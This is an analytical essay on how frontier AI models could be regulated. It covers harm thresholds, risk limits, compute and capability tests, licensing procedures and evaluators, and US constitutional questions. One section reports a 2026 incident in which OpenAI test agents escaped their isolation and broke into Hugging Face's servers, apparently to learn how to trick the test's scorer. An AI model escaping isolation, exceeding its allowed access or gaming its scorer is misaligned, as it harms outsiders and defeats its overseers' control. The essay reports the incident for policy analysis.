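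The size of the threshold is partly a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, set the thresholds at more than 100 people and $1 billion. Lawmakers later halved the number of people but kept the dollar figure. This raised the ratio from $10 million to $20 million per victim, which suggests that nobody derived either figure from the other.

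All of these texts also count only harm from a single incident or a specified event. Under the California and House definitions, a model could contribute to 100 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, for a total of 4,000 deaths, without crossing the threshold.

### Whether the line tolerates smaller harms

Critics of Anthropic's draft argue that it lets technology companies dictate what Tech Times UK calls "acceptable body counts". In their view, allowing the government to step in only once there are 51 victims implies that 50 are acceptable for the sake of progress.

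The threshold determines who controls a release and doesn't make smaller harms lawful. Victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still charge an executive who knowingly caused 40 deaths. The threat of damages also deters smaller harms better, because a large developer could pay for them. Any threshold above zero leaves some harm below it, and a threshold of zero would send almost every product to a regulator.

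Lawmakers can also attach lighter duties to smaller harms. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it injures even one person. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control or theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt.

This reply is convincing for a single small incident, but it is weaker if a bill also removes other ways to deal with small harms. Anthropic's draft would reportedly prevent other federal departments from suspending a model's development or use under its framework. If that wording also limited their existing powers, a regulator that can now act after ten deaths might have to wait for a much larger danger. The reply also barely addresses the 4,000 deaths in separate incidents. A law could cover these by adding up the deaths a model is likely to contribute to in a year.

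### A threshold with a probability in it

American rules for rocket launches provide an example of a complete threshold. Under *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a company may launch only if the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the general public is no more than 0.0001. A separate limit caps each member of the public's risk of death or serious injury at one in a million.

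The permitted probability falls as the possible accident gets larger. If a launch's only possible accident would cause 50 casualties, the chance of that accident could be at most 0.0001 ÷ 50, or 1 in 500,000. If it would cause 10 million casualties, the limit would be 1 in 100 billion.

The imaginary pandemic's 100 expected deaths are a million times the launch limit. But each person's risk is only 1 in 80 million, well below the limit for individuals, so an AI law would need the collective limit as well.

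No test of an AI model could show that it met a limit of 1 in 100 billion. To be 95% confident that an event's probability is below a given limit, a tester needs about three divided by that limit in independent trials, all without the event occurring. That is 1.5 million trials for a limit of 1 in 500,000 and 300 billion for a limit of 1 in 100 billion. Each trial would also have to reproduce the real situation, including the people who might misuse the model, which no laboratory can do.

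Rocket companies assess the safety of a launch without needing data from millions of launches. They calculate the risk from the chance of each failure, the path of the debris and the number of people below, and launch safety rules require results at least as cautious as past accidents and tests would support. AI developers can also calculate risk, but they have no comparable record of failures to check the result against.

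Launch operators must meet a further requirement for the worst accidents. *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance from the FAA, which licenses launches, describes three ways to meet it. The operator can rely on a system that ends a failing flight before it endangers people. It can show that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it occurred. Or it can show that the vehicle has a good enough reliability record.

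The first two methods are useful for AI because they don't depend on proving that a failure is extremely rare. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can switch a model off, somewhat as a launch operator can end a flight, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights. A legislature could therefore set a much lower threshold for publishing weights than for ordinary deployment, even for models with identical abilities.

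Copying the number itself would be a mistake. The launch limit does not account for benefits, so it would block a model with a 1-in-10-billion chance of causing 10 million deaths even if its medical discoveries would save thousands of lives. Regulators in other industries also disagree widely about acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

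Lawmakers would also have to say what the limit covers. American launch rules used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast waves. Regulators later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 per million, close to the old total of 90. Lawmakers could likewise set one limit for all AI catastrophes or separate limits for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. If the limit applied to each model separately, the total danger allowed would grow with the number of models.

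### Using a risk limit to choose capability tests

A risk limit can be useful even if nobody can directly check whether it has been exceeded. Koessler and colleagues propose using it to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safety measures. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to harm, and use it to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Testers then look for those abilities.

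Suppose that 200 criminals a year would try to use a model to shut down a hospital network, and that each success would kill five people on average. If the legislature accepted one expected death a year, the limit on each criminal's chance of success would be 1 in 1,000, since 200 × 0.001 × 5 = 1. Testers would look for the level of hacking skill at which the chance of success exceeded that limit. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the criminals from using the model, the limit for each of the remaining 20 would rise to 1 in 100.

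This method lets lawmakers treat different dangers consistently. Without it, the threshold for hacking might accidentally allow 100 times as many expected deaths as the threshold for biology. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after a worrying result, that the risk is acceptable. Developers could still look for cheaper ways to meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set it, which fits the earlier argument that the public should authorise the risks it bears.

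The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable assumptions and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different outside experts to estimate each step. They conclude that for now risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them, and that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds.

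A threshold also needs a baseline for measuring harm. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the harm that a model adds. But if ten developers have similar models, each can say that its own adds almost nothing to the danger from the other nine. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to. A public threshold could avoid this by comparing every model with a world in which none of the ten existed.

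Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A transfer could work similarly. The developer would decide when public exposure is below the lower limit, and the public body would decide when it is above the upper one. Between the limits, the developer would decide after giving officials its evidence.

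### Progress in estimating AI risk

Researchers have since tried to produce the missing estimates, with the most success on hacking risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage from each success. For one of the nine, cybersecurity experts estimated how these numbers would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking tests. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the other eight.

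In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), points out that company safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do but not for the actual risk.

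*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimate of added cybercrime damage with the $1 billion figure in SB 53. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under its assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. To bring that figure below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have.

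The authors chose most of these inputs themselves, and they left out the help AI gives defenders. They found that the total would still be about $18 billion if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing. They also note that SB 53 counts damage from one incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a model that raises the total by more than 0.2% adds more than $1 billion. The conclusion that the cost of public access exceeds $1 billion a year is therefore quite robust. But many ordinary tools that criminals find useful might also pass a threshold as low as $1 billion a year, so using it could give a public body decisions about fraud that the case for a transfer doesn't cover.

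For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any number. They treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. If an attack had five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that raised two of those chances to 90% would increase this to about 10%. Existing tests mostly measure the stages that depend on information. The later stages depend more on practical skill, and researchers have no agreed tests for how much AI helps with them.

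The danger that could kill the most people is thus among those with the weakest estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. Developers publish little that would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 9% for risk modelling and found minimal detail on how the company judged severity and probability.

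### What training compute misses

Until the estimates improve, laws have to set thresholds using measurable proxies for exposure. The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

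Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is therefore the most practical proxy for deciding whether the run needs permission.

Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and models with that ability would then no longer meet the American definitions, though they would be just as dangerous.

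A general compute threshold can miss small specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards or access, so a model's figure is the same whether ten employees use it or the developer publishes its weights.

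Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer review. For the same reason, a public body's power to refuse a release should not depend on compute alone.

### What capability tests miss

Testing a model's abilities comes closer to measuring the danger. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time. No model had done so before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

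The two companies handled these results differently under their own frameworks. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for hacking, so Mythos Preview's better score triggered no action under that policy. A common public threshold would have applied to both models.

A test score depends on how hard the testers try. Models completed up to 59% more of the simulated attack when testers let them process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A legal threshold therefore has to fix the token budget, or a developer could pass by testing with a small one. Small samples also make scores imprecise, since two successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

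Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not measure how many people want to misuse it, whether safeguards stop them, or how well their targets can defend themselves. Testing also comes too late to prevent the training run, or a theft of the weights before testing ends. A result that suggests the model is safe is less informative than one that suggests it is dangerous, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with a better prompt.

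The American executive order of June 2026 required a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. Secret questions are harder to train for and keep details of attacks from criminals. But if the threshold score is also secret, developers can't plan for it, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company. A hacking benchmark also doesn't measure risks from biological weapons.

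### What company size misses

Laws also use a company's revenue or spending, which accountants can check without testing anything. SB 53's line of $500 million in annual revenue is one example. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, which look at the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
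| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But a company's size indicates what it can afford and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

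A company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to enter a tier. Suppose an investor-funded developer spends $20 billion on a powerful model, uses it only for its own research and sells nothing. It would not even count as a large developer, because it has no revenue. Yet its internal use of the model could create serious risks, with no outside users to notice a problem. Allowing a company to qualify through either high revenue or high spending would close this gap.

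A size threshold also exempts small companies, which damages deter least because they could pay for less of the harm they caused. California's legislature recognized part of this problem in its findings for SB 53, which state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the gap for its strongest power, the emergency order, which the Secretary could issue against any frontier developer, whatever its size. But a small developer would count as a frontier developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the weaknesses of compute as a threshold would remain.

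### Who may change the thresholds

Since every proxy goes out of date, it matters who can revise it and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Who may change the proxy | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down, and it may also add individual models |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

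SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to give its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this. Those criteria favour compute over capability tests, although capability tests measure the danger more directly.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can change the compute threshold as methods improve, and it can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which lets it cover small but capable models.

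Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill would allow only increases, even though the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, since they let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

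The restriction is probably meant to keep the law focused on the leading developers, though the section that creates this power does not explain it. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will train models that use more than 10^26 operations but are far behind the frontier, and inflation will push more companies over the financial thresholds. Raising the figures would help keep such companies outside the law. The restriction also prevents officials from extending their own authority to new companies without a vote in Congress.

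Courts may also limit officials' power to lower a threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and that recent doctrine makes it harder for agencies to update definitions. But Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by granting the power explicitly, so the courts are a weak reason to withhold it.

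The restriction would be less of a problem if Congress could act quickly. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A dangerous model could be in use for a long time before Congress lowered a threshold to cover it.

Congress could let officials lower a threshold for, say, a year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress confirmed it. It could also add a capability test as an alternative to the compute threshold. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 did this by covering any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators narrowed it by replacing the test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

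SB 53's yearly review and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds don't cover the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Leaving those figures to elected legislators makes sense because the figures reflect how much harm the public will accept. For the same reason, it makes sense for legislators to decide what probability of harm is acceptable, which they have so far left to officials and courts.

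## How a licensing system would work

Once a legislature has settled which models are dangerous enough to cover, it needs a procedure for deciding about each one. The strictest is to require a licence, which a developer must obtain before acting. Acting without one is unlawful, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Registration, certification and audits can look like licensing but are weaker. Through registration, the authority learns who is doing what, but officials cannot reject a properly completed form even if they think the model is dangerous. In certification, a qualified body states that a model or company meets a standard, but a developer may go ahead without certification unless the law requires it. In an audit, auditors check a company's conduct against a set of rules and report their findings.

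The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to register and to pay for a yearly audit. A large developer would owe $10,000 for each day it operated a frontier model without registering. Only the organisations that evaluate the very largest developers would need a licence.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for considering licences for frontier models themselves. They expected self-regulation to be insufficient, but reserved licensing for the most dangerous activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker methods seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

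### One model from application to revocation

Suppose a developer called Larch wants to build a frontier model, and the law requires one licence to train it and another to deploy it.

A firm applies for a license before it starts a training run. It describes how much compute it will use, how it will protect the weights from theft, what abilities it expects the model to have, and which test results would make it stop. The firm bears the burden of proof, so if its security plan is inadequate, the run does not start, and officials only have to tell the firm what is missing.

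When the model is ready, Larch applies for the second licence and hands over its evidence, including tests that went badly. Larch also bears this burden, because nobody else has the records. The law could treat a missing result as unfavourable, so that Larch gains nothing by withholding it.

Outside evaluators then test the model with and without its safeguards. Their results will often be unclear, and under a strict rule Larch would then not get approval. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a middle course when testers find no severe danger but remain notably uncertain. The developer could deploy the model under careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months, with limits on sharing the weights with risky recipients.

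If the tests show that some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the authority can attach conditions to the license. It might require Larch to check its customers' identities or restrict fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a new purpose. The authority should have to link each condition to a danger, and Larch should have to show that any cheaper safeguard it prefers would work as well.

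The authority then approves the model, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Larch still bears the burden of proof, so officials can refuse if the company has not shown that the model is safe enough. If officials miss the deadline, the model stays inside the company, and Larch needs a court that can order them to decide. If a model poses a severe danger that no safeguard reliably controls, Anderljung and colleagues say the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it.

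After approval, the burden of proof moves to the authority, and Larch may serve its customers until officials show that it has broken a condition of its licence. But Larch holds most of the evidence, so the licence must require it to keep records, report incidents and reassess the risk when someone discovers a new way to make the model more capable.

A one-year licence requires Larch to prove its case again at renewal. To revoke the licence sooner, the authority must prove a violation or a new danger. Suppose a test in the eleventh month suggests but does not prove that the model could help someone make a pathogen. Officials could not revoke the licence on that evidence, but they could refuse to renew it a month later. If the licence lasted five years, the public would face that possible danger for about four more years. Short licences are therefore safer while the science is changing quickly,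 though they make it harder for customers to rely on a model.

### What needs a licence

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into three stages, which are setting up hardware, training and deployment. A law could require a separate licence for each stage or a single licence with conditions that apply throughout. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

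*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would create three licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took a different approach in their 2023 framework, which Smith cites as an early bipartisan call for licensing.

| Proposal | Who needs the licence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's training licence | A developer | A training run above 10^25 operations |
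| ControlAI's compute licence | A cloud provider or data centre | Running a facility above 10^17 operations per second |
| ControlAI's application licence | A company building on a licensed model | Developing a product that uses the model |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | A company that develops advanced models | Developing such models |
| FRONTIER Act | An independent evaluator | Assessing the largest developers |

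A training licence takes effect before there is a model to steal or misuse, but officials must decide whether to grant it without being able to test the model. They can at least assess the developer's security and its plans for stopping training.

The compute licence would give the authority a second source of information, because data centres would have to identify their customers and track their hardware. A facility running at 10^17 operations per second would need just over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the licence would cover facilities much too small to train a frontier model quickly by themselves. This would help officials notice a developer that split a run between several facilities, but many operators with no connection to frontier AI would also need a licence.

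ControlAI's application licence would be automatic for products that did not significantly increase a model's abilities. None of its three proposed licences covers deployment in general, so any conditions on releasing the model itself would have to be part of the training licence.

Licensing companies rather than individual models saves officials work. If five developers each released eight models a year, officials would review five companies instead of 40 models. However, a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so a company licence works best as a first check on security and management.

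### A break-in during an internal test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained the ability to run commands on its servers. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

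A research prototype that OpenAI used only internally led the attack on Hugging Face, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Neither had the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

A licence for deployment alone would not have covered this test, because OpenAI was not offering the prototype to customers. It could have set conditions on the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers used. Smith describes a stronger version, in which a developer can get a deployment licence only if it trained the model safely and securely. That would give a developer a reason to be careful before deployment, but only with models it planned to release.

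Before the break-in, Anderljung and colleagues argued that a deployment licence might be inadequate because thieves can steal a model before release, companies use models internally first, and some models are never meant for wide release. The break-in was a real case in which internal use harmed an outsider.

A licence covering internal use might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents, and an official reading its plan might have agreed. A more useful condition would require monitoring that stops a test as soon as an agent reaches a system outside it. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, but that period would begin only once the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, which in this case might have taken a week.

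Licensing could also make such accidents more common, because evaluators can measure a model's full hacking ability only by testing it without safeguards. A law that requires these tests therefore needs rules for running them safely, including when a public body or an independent evaluator does the testing.

### China's filing system

China's existing review system applies to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, available in translation from AGORA) exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

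A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central internet regulator and one for the generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can suspend the service.

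The measures use the word "filing" and do not explicitly require it before release. In practice, as the Global Network Initiative notes, a provider needs approval before deployment, so the system is much closer to licensing than to registration.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the central regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to products that use a model already on file. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 filings and 481 registrations at the end of February. Filings averaged about 56 a month from March to October.

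These figures show that a government can process many services before release, and that a simpler procedure for products built on approved models can save work. They do not show how strict the review is, because the notice leaves out refusals and waiting times. The review also has a different purpose from licensing high-risk AI development. The measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit discrimination, violations of privacy and content that incites subversion. Officials may be able to check a chatbot's political answers much faster than they could judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

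Without legal limits that a court enforces, officials elsewhere could use a safety licence for political censorship too.

### Licensing the evaluators

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that safety standards for frontier models were at an early stage. Since then, companies have written safety frameworks, and California and New York have made them compulsory for large developers. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that adds independent audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. The FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing organisations to judge whether the frameworks and the safety measures behind them are good enough.

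An organisation applying for this licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

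Each of the largest developers would then hire a licensed evaluator and give it access to company records, staff and systems. The evaluator would examine internal use as well as releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to both the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would have another seven days to judge whether those fixes were adequate.

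An unfavorable evaluation would not by itself stop a model. The developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or file the required reports. The bill sets no explicit penalty for rejecting a recommended fix, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. The developer would probably make the final decision about less serious risks.

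Supporters value this design's flexibility. Fathom points out that the bill does not write any one testing method into law. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects licensed evaluators to compete for business, since no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

A developer might, however, want an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Suppose an honest report has a 50% chance of costing an evaluator a contract worth $30 million, while a lenient report has a 5% chance of costing it a licence worth $200 million. The expected cost is $15 million for the honest report and $10 million for the lenient one. If the Under Secretary assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators would no longer risk losing the contract by being honest.

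The bill relies on revocation instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it verified failed the safety standard, unless the evaluator had recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. But officials might not discover the failure until after a disaster, and the bill would protect the evaluator from nearly all resulting lawsuits. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The risk of losing its licence would therefore be an evaluator's main reason not to be too lenient.

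### The standard of approval

The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk has the advantage of accounting for the benefits lost when a useful model is blocked. But a developer could pass the test while taking risks that would be easy to avoid.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes the test. Now suppose three more months of safety work would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%. The delay would cost about $5 billion in benefits and prevent $8 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile. But the test would not require it, because the benefits already exceed the expected harm.

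Under a better standard, the licensing authority would also ask whether any further safeguard or delay would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. The developer would face a heavier burden because it would have to explain why it had rejected each serious alternative.

Other proposals avoid weighing benefits case by case. Anderljung and colleagues would grant a deployment licence to a developer that showed it had met specified safety standards. This is more predictable, but a developer could meet every standard and still release a model with a danger the standards did not cover. ControlAI would prohibit any system without a safety case, a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. This rule is much stricter, and researchers may not yet know how to satisfy it for the most capable models.

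Under the FRONTIER Act, a private evaluator would weigh each model's benefits against its risks. One evaluator might count all of a model's medical discoveries as benefits, while another might count only those that existing models could not make. The same model could then pass with the first evaluator and fail with the second, and the developer would choose which evaluator to use.

The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments. These could reduce the evaluators' discretion by stating which benefits count and how to compare them with deaths. Those instructions would have more authority if Congress wrote them into the statute.

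### Barriers to entry and delay

Approval costs favour large companies, but less so for frontier models than for most products. For a company spending $1 billion on AI development, $20 million in licensing costs would add 2%. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Automatic approval could protect companies that only build products on licensed models. The risk of favouring established companies is greater if the rules require a method that only the leading developers know how to use.

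Delay is harder to avoid. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Suppose an authority has five teams, each of which takes two months to review a model. Together they can review 30 models a year. If developers submit 40 a year, 20 models will be waiting after two years, and a new applicant will wait eight months for a review to begin. Two more teams would raise capacity to 42 a year and prevent the backlog.

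A legislature can therefore prevent much of the delay by funding enough staff, but it may not. It could protect developers by tying the authority's budget to the number of applications, or by allowing limited deployment to vetted customers during the review. Automatic approval after a deadline would have the same weakness as the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint.

### Published weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so refusing to renew the licence would come too late, and conditions such as identity checks would have little effect. Officials would therefore have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards and other people had already improved it.

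Even if a developer shares a model's weights with only some people, the weights can become public. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week, users had posted them on several websites in violation of the terms.

The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification if doing so required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report, but would not need permission. A licensing law could instead let the developer offer the model through its own computers for a year, and then publish the weights only if no severe danger had appeared. The year would reveal some kinds of misuse, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

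Critics can argue that published weights let independent researchers study a model and give small companies an alternative to the leading developers. They can add that refusing to license an American model would do little for safety if Americans could already download an equally capable Chinese one.

A licensing authority has good reason to count only the danger that a model adds to what is already available, as Anderljung and colleagues propose. It could do this by refusing a licence only when the model's weights would give people a dangerous ability that no published model already provides. The comparison should include only models that people can already download, because a rival developer may change its plan to publish.

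### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that model weights deserve similar protection.

If courts treated publishing a model's weights as protected speech, officials might have to prove that publication is dangerous before refusing a licence, whereas licensing usually requires the applicant to prove safety. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, that any restraint before a court's decision must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

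The government could answer that weights are mainly instructions for a machine, and that the law regulates what the machine can do rather than the ideas it expresses. This answer is stronger if the law covers only abilities such as hacking or designing pathogens. A Chinese-style review of political content would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The free-speech argument is strongest against a licence for publishing weights, which is the decision for which prior approval matters most. It is weaker against licences for training runs and internal use, because the developer is not publishing anything.

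A law that made a private evaluator's refusal final might also face a constitutional challenge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for others, partly because it gave regulatory power to private parties. Congress could reduce the risk of a similar challenge by having the evaluator recommend a decision and a public official make it.

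## The comparison with medicines and aircraft

The United States already requires government approval before anyone can sell a new drug or aircraft design. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported in May that the administration was studying a similar rule for AI. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said developers would release models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (one approved by the Food and Drug Administration). But the order Trump signed in June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Whether the administration was right to drop the idea depends on why approval works for drugs and aircraft, and on how similar frontier models are to them.

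### How a medicine reaches patients

A drug company first tests a new compound on animals, then applies to the FDA to test it on people and must include the animal results. Early trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and later ones test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA gets most of its safety data from phase 3 trials, which are larger and longer and so more likely to reveal rare side effects. About 25–30% of the drugs in these trials move on to the next phase.

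The company then submits all its results, and FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide. Under the federal drug statute, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The company bears the burden of proof, as a federal appeals court explained in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use stated on the label. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally may not promote those uses.

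After approval, officials need evidence of danger to take a drug off the market. Federal regulations (eCFR) let the FDA withdraw approval if experience or new tests show a drug is unsafe. The health secretary can suspend approval at once for an "imminent hazard", but the company then gets a prompt hearing. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency is most powerful before a drug goes on sale and much less effective afterwards.

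Congress moved the decision about whether a drug could be sold from companies to the FDA in stages, mostly after disasters. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

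Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. This waiting period nearly failed to stop thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review applications, required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and prohibited sales without the agency's approval.

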